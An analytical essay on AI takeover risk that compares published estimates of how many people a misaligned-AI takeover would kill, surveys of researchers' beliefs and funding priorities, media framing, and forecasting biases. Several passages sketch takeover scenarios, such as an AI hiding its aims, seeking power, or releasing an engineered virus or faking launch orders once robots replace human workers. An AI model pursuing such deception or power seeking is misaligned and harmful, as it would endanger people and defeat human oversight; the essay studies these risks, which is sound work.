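Several commenters on the LessWrong copy think Greenblatt's estimate of 5 per cent for the takeover itself is too low. They argue that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and any rival AI that people might build. Once it had enough robots to do without human workers, it could remove these threats by releasing an engineered virus.

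The history of coups is a poor guide to whether an AI takeover would kill everyone. Coups are often surprisingly bloodless, which partly persuaded Greenblatt that a takeover might be too. But human coup leaders want a population to rule and have to worry about sanctions if they commit a massacre, and an AI might have neither concern. Greenblatt has a better argument about timing. In *AI 2027*, a detailed takeover scenario from 2025, the AI systems build up power gradually. Mass killing early on would only have provoked a stronger response, and by the end the AIs had practically won, so they didn't need to kill people to take over.

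One commenter suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking military systems or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of the world's people, and that AI systems might make the resulting nuclear winter more or less deadly during a takeover.

If these arguments are right, the number of deaths depends heavily on how powerful the AI is when it acts. An AI with a narrow lead over humanity would have more reason to kill people than one that was far ahead and could safely leave them alone. Gradual AI progress might therefore make a takeover easier to prevent but deadlier if it happened.

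### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin expects that a takeover would kill either relatively few people or almost everyone, and doubts that it would kill something like half of humanity. He gives three main reasons. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately until they stopped the AI or it exterminated them to end the threat. Societies also tend to limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer catastrophic losses, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. Finally, only a narrow range of AI abilities and intentions would kill about half of us. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

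The comparison is limited because a crash is over in seconds, while a takeover might last for years and reach different places at different times. Large disasters can also fall between killing nearly everyone and killing hardly anyone, as the Black Death did when it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population. Levin's point about resistance is more convincing, because an AI that had already killed billions would have little reason to trust the survivors.

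Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, likewise thinks a death rate near 35 per cent is implausible, and that rates below 5 per cent and above 95 per cent are each more likely. This needn't contradict Greenblatt, whose 35 per cent is an average. If a third of the takeovers that leave survivors killed 97 per cent of people and the rest killed 3 per cent, the average would be about 35 per cent.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, so they cover every way superintelligence might turn out, including the good ones. If AI does take over, he estimates that about 89 per cent of people would die on average.

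He doesn't show how he got the last figure from the first three, but two assumptions reproduce it. If takeovers happen only in the 37 per cent of cases with substantial deaths, and half of humanity dies in the middle group, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89 per cent.

This leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, though Levin thinks low death tolls are common. If such takeovers made up 20 of the 63 percentage points, the expected share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 33 ÷ 57, or 58 per cent, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

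### Estimates that expect more survivors

MacAskill is more optimistic. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, he put the human species' chance of surviving past 2100, if AI disempowers humanity, above 50 per cent and "maybe" at 80 per cent or more. He calculates that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of that. He also thinks that very few AI systems would need to care about keeping humans alive. Their reasons might include nostalgia, promises they made to win human allies, or a wish to run experiments on people.

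This argument may understate how hard it would be for people to survive. A few sympathetic AI systems could protect people only if they had enough power to stop the others from destroying the Earth. His estimate is also about whether the species survives, so it could be right even if billions of people died. And he has a broader range of events in mind than Greenblatt does, since he thinks people would feel fairly comfortable with most forms of disempowerment.

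In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance of AI takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of one. Together, these figures imply a 50 per cent chance of mass death if AI takes over. He later explained that by "most" he meant more than half of humanity, not everyone. The 11 per cent covers only the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, but he expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall within those years.

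Christiano warned readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next. That caution applies at least as much to the other estimates.

| Source | What the estimate assumes | Chance that everyone dies | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Misaligned AI seizes effectively all power | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |
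| Levin | AI takeover | No separate figure | About 89% of people die on average |
| Christiano | AI takeover | No separate figure | 50% chance that most people die (calculated) |
| MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson | AI disempowers humanity | Perhaps 20% or less by 2100 (calculated) | No estimate |

### When the answer matters

Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about these numbers probably shouldn't change what people do. His examples are wide ones, such as whether extinction is 10 or 90 per cent likely if AI takes over, and whether 25 or 90 per cent of people would die on average. His reason is that a takeover would leave any survivors disempowered and probably make the long-run future much worse. Christiano thinks the chance that everyone literally dies matters, but he also says it makes little difference to his own priorities.

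They are right about whether to work on preventing a takeover. If the chance of one were 10 per cent, for illustration, expected deaths would be 400 million on Greenblatt's estimate and 720 million on a 90 per cent death rate. Either toll is reason enough to try to prevent a takeover.

Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone could matter a great deal to someone who cares specifically about extinction and is deciding whether to prioritise AI takeover or engineered pandemics. Suppose takeover has a 10 per cent chance of happening and pandemics have a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a quarter of takeovers cause extinction, takeover contributes 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk and pandemics are the greater danger, but if nine in ten do, takeover contributes 9 points and is the greater danger. A person who thinks permanent disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction would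 prioritise takeover in both cases.

Whether a takeover would kill everyone also matters for work that would help only if a takeover were under way. Greenblatt points out that some measures could save lives even if they didn't stop takeover in the long run, for example by limiting deaths from failed attempts. Defences against pandemics might do this. Training AI systems to care slightly about people might also be worthwhile if a small motive could decide whether people survive, but it would achieve little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only a narrow range of AI motives would keep people alive.

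The case against racing to build superintelligence also weakens if leaders expect most of their citizens to survive an AI takeover, even though a takeover would leave every country powerless.

The answer also affects what people can honestly tell the public. Many listeners care more about whether their families will live than about who controls distant galaxies, so "AI could take over" and "AI will kill everyone" are very different warnings to them. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate can say that a takeover could kill billions of people and might kill us all. To say that it would kill everyone, they also have to argue that the AI would have no reason strong enough to make it spare anybody.

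## What AI safety researchers believe and where their effort goes

Surveys show that AI safety researchers worry a great deal about misaligned AI but disagree about how it would cause a catastrophe. Many also want more work on dangers that don't involve misalignment. There is much less evidence about how they spend their money and time than about their opinions.

### What they believed in 2020

The most detailed survey of beliefs about particular scenarios is now old. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. The survey, published in 2021, asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of these was to have been the cause:

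- Superintelligence: a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Influence-seeking AI: training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as a fall in reported crime, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
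- War: AI makes a war between humans worse.
- Misuse: somebody deliberately uses AI to bring about the catastrophe.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for a sixth option, "other". The first three scenarios are forms of AI takeover, and the median respondent gave them 50 per cent in total. So takeover was the leading worry, but the classic superintelligence scenario was only a small part of it.

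The similar medians don't mean that each researcher thought the scenarios about equally likely. Suppose six researchers each give 50 per cent to a different scenario and 10 per cent to each of the other five. Every scenario then gets one answer of 50 and five of 10, so every median is 10 per cent, even though each researcher considers a different scenario by far the most likely.

Respondents to the survey disagreed widely about which scenarios were likely. Of the respondents, 89 per cent gave at least two scenarios a chance of 10 per cent or less, yet every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Answers about superintelligence were 13 percentage points from the mean on average, compared with about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option. Most respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. The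 median was 2 on a scale from 0, which meant choosing answers at random, to 6, which meant the certainty one has about a fair dice.

The 50 per cent figure for takeover deserves some suspicion, because three of the survey's six options were takeover scenarios. A respondent with no opinion who spread their probability evenly would also have given takeover 50 per cent. But some of the scenarios respondents described under "other" were variations on takeover, so the true share may have been higher.

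The survey also found that 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This is good evidence that they weren't fixated on one scenario, but it doesn't show that they had come to find superintelligence implausible. The estimates were shares of a total, so if a researcher became more worried about war, the share for superintelligence would fall even if it seemed as dangerous as ever.

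According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which discusses an unpublished part of the results, respondents put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 per cent, with answers ranging from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Policy workers worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and technical workers about technical failures. The gap was roughly 10 versus 15 per cent. People may choose work that fits their beliefs, or they may come to believe in the problem they work on.

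Four years later, *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reported on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many still thought takeover by misaligned AI was the main threat, though the interviewers found more opposition to this and other standard views than they had expected.

### What they wanted in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers surveyed the attendees, and 59 let them publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, and nine people gave 70 per cent or more.

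The question didn't mention AI, so some of that probability comes from other causes. One respondent thought full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about and was mostly worried about the side effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

The organisers then asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

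| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making good futures better | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more work on human takeover. The slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) after 2032. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, so the average hides a split, as the medians did in 2020.

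These answers are about where additional effort should go, so someone who considers misaligned AI the worst threat could still answer −1 because so many people already work on it. The question also didn't specify whether the total budget was fixed. Under a fixed budget, an increase for one problem has to come out of another, but someone who imagined a growing budget could favor increases for every problem.

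Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. Again, this may mean only that technical work already has more of the resources it needs.

MacAskill ran a separate survey at the same event, and 16 attendees answered. He asked them to rank the areas to which they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. AI's effect on how people reason and make decisions tied for third place with the governance of a world that already has AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

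Sixteen people are too few to establish much about the order, as MacAskill warned, and they may differ from the attendees who didn't answer. Some readers also complained that the larger survey's organisers had mostly invited people who already shared their outlook. Still, both surveys are strong evidence that leaders of this community consider more than one scenario, and at least some of them would send their best recruit to work on the risk of coups.

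### Where the money and labour go

In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to AI-enabled concentration of power, after adjusting for quality. By that guess, power concentration would get between 1 and 9 per cent of the combined total for the two problems.

He presented this as a rough impression and gave no calculation. There seems to be no public count of the community's grants or staff by scenario that could confirm it. Such a count would also be difficult because some work applies to several scenarios. For example, an engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft makes it harder for terrorists to obtain them, and may also make it harder for a misaligned system to escape or for a would-be dictator to steal a copy.

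Sorting the spending by outcome would be harder still, because work that prevents takeover reduces the risk of both extinction and disempowerment. Very little of the work is labelled as extinction prevention, which fits what Kasirzadeh and a collaborator found: few AI safety papers explicitly mention extinction.

If MacAskill's guess is even roughly right, the critics have a point about effort. The community would be concentrating heavily on one path to catastrophe, misaligned AI, whether or not its members expect that path to end in extinction. Whether this is too much depends partly on the expected loss from each problem. In the logarithmic model used earlier, if work on each problem is equally effective, a 10 to 1 split is right when the expected loss from misaligned AI is ten times that from power concentration. If it is only five times as large, an extra unit of effort would do twice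 as much good on power concentration as on misaligned AI.

Only an extreme view would justify a split of 100 to 1. But the ratio covers only two communities, and many judges, journalists and civil servants already try to stop people from seizing power, even if few of them think about AI. One summit respondent argued similarly that national security agencies would probably deal with bioterrorism, so the community should worry more about authoritarian states.

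### What other AI researchers worry about

Most people who do AI research aren't part of the AI risk community. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. In one version of the survey's main question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

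AI Impacts collected the answers for its next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent for the same outcome. The median doubled, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion could move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

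The survey also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares of respondents who considered each one worthy of substantial or extreme concern:

| Scenario | Share |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% |
| Dangerous groups obtain powerful tools, authoritarian rulers control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
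| A powerful AI has badly chosen goals | 46% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% |

So AI researchers in general worry more about misinformation and authoritarian rule than about misaligned AI, which is close to what the critics in Noema would want. But how concerned they are about an outcome doesn't show how likely they think it is. A respondent might be sure that deepfakes will spread, put extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent, and tick "extreme concern" for both. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question, though those who named something else could still take a 10 per cent risk seriously.

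A smaller and weaker poll had a similar result. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes the outlet Cybernews's October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. Most thought the major risks came from how people would use AI and from its effects on society.

People who study AI's risks or help to govern it also worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasoning. The 272 participants rated 24 risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the share who named each risk among their top three. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1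 per cent.

All these results depend on who answers. About 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people attending an event at Harvard on AI's existential risks. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. Because they had chosen to attend, their answers are weak evidence of what anyone else believes, but they show how much selection can affect a survey's results.

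Survey answers also depend on how questions are worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the way AI Impacts frames its question. In the survey's latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but did not give the same chance to every occupation being automated until 2098. People whose forecasts can differ by 56 years on such similar questions probably don't have precise views about extinction either.

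### How bad is a catastrophe?

Surveys also use very different thresholds for disaster. The Delphi participants thought that 18 of the 24 risks had a greater than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That would include a severe financial crash or a disaster that 99.9 per cent of people survived.

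The Forecasting Research Institute distinguished more carefully between levels of harm when it surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, between May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert saw a 1 per cent chance if AI progress was slow, and 5 per cent if it was rapid, that by 2050 there would be an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years.

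Extinction should be even less likely, since nearly every sudden extinction would pass the 10 per cent mark first. An earlier tournament run by the institute asked about catastrophe and extinction separately. IDM reports that the tournament's forecast of extinction from AI this century was near 3 per cent. One reader calculated from the results that the middle 90 per cent of forecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding the seven who answered zero.

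| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | Existential catastrophe because of AI, possibly with survivors | Median about 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, late 2024 | The same | Median 10% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
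| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | More than 10% of people die in an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | Median expert 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |

The 10 per cent in the fifth row and the 3 per cent in the last can't be combined to work out what share of catastrophes end in extinction, because different forecasters answered the two questions years apart and the higher figure assumes rapid progress. Counting deaths also misses part of what the AI risk community fears. If people permanently lost control of their future but nobody died, that wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the institute's question.

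Its panel considered political decline separately. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. This supports worrying about AI and authoritarianism, but it isn't an estimate of permanent tyranny, because a country that loses its democracy can regain it.

### Two outcomes in one number

AI Impacts and the summit's organisers both asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so we can't tell from their results how likely either group of respondents thinks extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 9 per cent chance and disempowerment with survivors a 1 per cent chance will answer 10 per cent, and so will someone with the opposite estimates, though only the first is focused on extinction.

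Suppose, for simplicity, that the summit's median of 25 per cent referred only to AI takeovers. If a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt first estimated, the chance of extinction would be about 6 per cent. If nine in ten did, it would be 22.5 per cent. One respondent volunteered that they put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The published numbers don't show how many others would have said the same.

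A joint question also can't show whether concern has shifted between extinction and loss of control. AI researchers might have become more afraid of either one between 2023 and late 2024, and the median would have risen in the same way. These surveys therefore can't test Hutchinson's impression that longtermists have turned away from extinction.

The second half of the question also has problems. One summit respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today were gone. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers. Another respondent pointed out that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad, so the total isn't strictly an estimate of existential catastrophe either.

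AI Impacts has also asked researchers how good or bad the long-run effects of highly capable AI would be. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reports that in 2022 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effects, a category in which extinction is only an example. In the 2023 survey, as quoted by IFLScience, 38 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. Between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance above 10 per cent. Mentioning disempowerment may have raised the answers a little, but the questions differed in other ways, so the gap between these results doesn't measure how many respondents expect disempowerment without extinction.

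The 2020 survey asked about extinction together with cases in which humanity survived but fell permanently and drastically short of its potential. A joint question makes sense for someone who considers the two outcomes about equally bad and wants to know the total danger, but the answer is misleading when people repeat it as an estimate of extinction alone. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* did this when it reported that people working on alignment mostly gave about a 10 per cent chance that unaligned AI would "result in human extinction".

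### What reaches the public

The same thing happens in the news. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano was describing a takeover. His earlier estimates show that he thinks a takeover might well leave most people alive, but a reader who saw only the headline would assume he was predicting extinction.

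The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within the next decade. The summary at the top of the article changes this to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four. The article also quotes David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a non-profit that works on AI's risks to society. He describes people delegating decisions to AI and "handing over more and more power to it" as it automates the economy. That sounds much more like gradual disempowerment than the sudden end the title suggests.

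Some of this emphasis comes from the AI safety community itself rather than from editors. Hubinger wrote about AI killing all humans in his own post, and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* mentions no outcome from AI except extinction. The statement's introduction acknowledges that people are discussing a broad range of important and urgent risks, but says the statement is short because the most severe risks can be difficult to raise.

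## Does dwelling on one story distort probability estimates?

Someone who spends years reading and arguing about AI killing everyone may come to think it's more likely than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have found several ways this could happen. Their classic experiments weren't about AI, and most lasted only a few minutes, so they can only suggest where to look for mistakes. Other habits of reasoning could make extinction seem less likely than it is.

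### Details that make a story convincing

Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. People often judge otherwise, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail makes it sound more like Linda, and 85 per cent of the students chose it.

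Expertise did not reliably prevent this error. Practising doctors made it 91 per cent of the time, on average, when judging patients' symptoms. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when the comparison was obvious, but 36 per cent of them still got it wrong.

The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding the invasion as a cause more than tripled the estimate, although both events together cannot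 be more likely than the suspension alone.

Students did the same with natural disasters. They put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this raises their estimate of both occurring.

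A story about extinction supplies causes in the same way. Suppose an AI company automates its own research, and the resulting system hides its aims and releases an engineered virus once robots can run the power stations. This story is less likely than the claim that AI will kill everyone, because AI could kill everyone in other ways. But it may seem more likely, because each event makes the next easier to believe. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story of this kind, about a fictional AI named Sable.

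Stories about other catastrophes have the same weakness. A reader could easily find Kasirzadeh's detailed scenario for 2040 more convincing than the plain statement that civilisation will collapse. If the conjunction fallacy counts against the extinction view, it also counts against the accumulative view.

Yudkowsky knew about the problem long before he co-wrote the book. In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, he discusses the forecasters' experiment and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. He warned about the fallacy again in 2008, in a chapter on cognitive biases for a book about global catastrophic risks. His refusal to say which weapon a superintelligence would use fits this advice, since every added detail would make the prediction less likely to come true. But people who know about a bias can still fall for it. When the two statements about Linda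 appeared in a list of eight, doctoral students with advanced training in decision theory did about as badly as beginners.

The forecasters' experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the analysts who were asked only about a suspension never thought of Poland and guessed too low. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. A detailed story about AI might therefore correct an estimate that was too low because the reader didn't know how extinction could happen, or it might push the estimate too high. The only way to tell is to examine the steps in the story.

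### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even to people who don't explain how it would happen. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Having some students also explain the victory made no further difference.

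In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Carroll attributes the results to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event likely if it comes to mind easily.

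Researchers who have pictured an AI takeover hundreds of times will find it easy to picture, so they may overestimate its probability. The football result is a reason for caution about this inference, because the effect appeared in one prediction but not in a closely related one. The students also imagined a single event for a short time, whereas AI researchers who spend years imagining a takeover also spend years hearing objections to it. The experiments don't show how those years affect the researchers' estimates.

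The availability heuristic could just as easily make people underestimate the probability of extinction, because they have no memory of such an event. Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point about people on flood plains, who tend to prepare only for floods as bad as those they have seen. A minister who has dealt with recessions for twenty years can imagine another recession more easily than human extinction. An AI executive may have spent just as long imagining cures for diseases. People who worry about extinction have also practised imagining one kind of outcome, and it would be odd if they were the only ones biased by it.

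### What "something else" leaves out

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for effects like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and usually assign a higher probability when the same event is described in more detail. "Death due to an accident" covers the same cases as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident", but the longer version seems more likely.

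In the theory, each description has some support, roughly the strength of the evidence for it as it appears to the person judging. If s(A) is the support for outcome A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose "AI kills everyone this century" has a support of 2 and "something else happens" has a support of 8 (the figures are invented). The judged probability of extinction is then 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. Describing either outcome in more detail can change this estimate without any new evidence about AI. If a writer spells out the alternatives (developers learn to align AI, governments agree to stop, progress stalls, or AI takes over and leaves survivors) and this raises their support to 18, the judged probability of extinction falls to 10 per cent. If the writer instead spells out five routes to extinction and this raises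 its support to 4, while the alternatives stay at 8, the probability rises to 33 per cent.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested the theory on doctors. At Stanford, 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

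In Tel Aviv, 52 expert doctors read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live for between one and ten years, or live longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164 per cent. All four averages were also higher than the rates in the medical literature, so in this case we can say the doctors guessed too high.

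The error disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Some medical students estimated a 78 per cent chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay, and others estimated a 21 per cent chance that he would die there, a total of 99 per cent. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overestimate the possibilities a description specifies, not necessarily the one they are asked about. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that estimates for two opposite outcomes can add up to more or less than 100 per cent.

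If the rule is roughly right, just asking people whether AI will cause extinction shouldn't raise their estimates much. A question that describes several ways for AI to kill everyone and mentions the alternatives only as "something else" might raise them a lot. Support theory also predicts that the wording of the 2020 survey of safety researchers raised estimates for the scenarios it described relative to "other", though "other" still had the highest median.

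Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Someone estimating the risk of extinction could do the same by writing stories of human survival as detailed as the one about Sable.

### Splitting an argument into steps

Breaking a story into steps is a natural way to avoid the conjunction fallacy, because it makes people notice how many things have to happen. But it can also make their estimates too low.

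The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. *Threat Model Literature Review*, which compares several accounts of how misaligned AI could cause catastrophe, summarises his argument in six claims. The table gives Carlsmith's probability for each claim, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

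| Claim | Probability | Probability of this claim and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
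| This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith's estimate of existential catastrophe from this cause by 2070 was about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10 per cent. His argument ends with disempowerment, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction. If a quarter of such takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt first guessed, the original 5 per cent would imply a little over a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

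Yudkowsky calls the typical error in this kind of estimate the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast that Nate Silver, an American election analyst, made in August 2015 about Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and assumed a 50 per cent chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2 per cent (0.5⁶). Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who had survived the first three stages would clearly have been stronger than Silver assumed, so his chance at the fourth should have been well above 50 per cent.

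People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and these small doubts add up when the probabilities are multiplied. Six steps at 95 per cent each give a combined probability of 74 per cent, while six at 80 per cent give 26 per cent. *Threat Model Literature Review* suggests that Carlsmith's method may have lowered his estimate for this reason.

A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps on the list. For example, a company might deploy a dangerous system by mistake, without a strong incentive to do so. *Threat Model Literature Review* reports that, for this reason, Carlsmith treated 5 per cent as a lower bound and would have added a couple of percentage points.

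When several routes lead to the same outcome, the outcome can be much more likely than any one route. Suppose there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 per cent chance. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of catastrophe. Someone who studied only one route would put the risk at 5 per cent. But the routes to an AI catastrophe are probably not independent, because most of them require AI to become much more capable. In the extreme case where all five happen together or not at all, the total risk is still 5 per cent.

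Breaking survival into steps can also make it look unlikely. Someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each an 80 per cent chance, would put the chance of survival at 26 per cent. The estimate then depends heavily on which outcome they chose to break into steps.

Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with fewer premises. He told critics he didn't think scenarios outside his six claims made up more than about half of the risk. He also treated his estimates as very uncertain, giving a range from 0.1 to 40 per cent.

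His later increase doesn't show that the method was wrong. Raising only the two 40 per cent steps, to 60 per cent each, would have brought the total to about 12 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes the earlier steps into account. A critic who invokes the multiple-stage fallacy therefore still has to say which of Carlsmith's six probabilities are too low or which scenarios he missed.

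### Can evidence change the argument?

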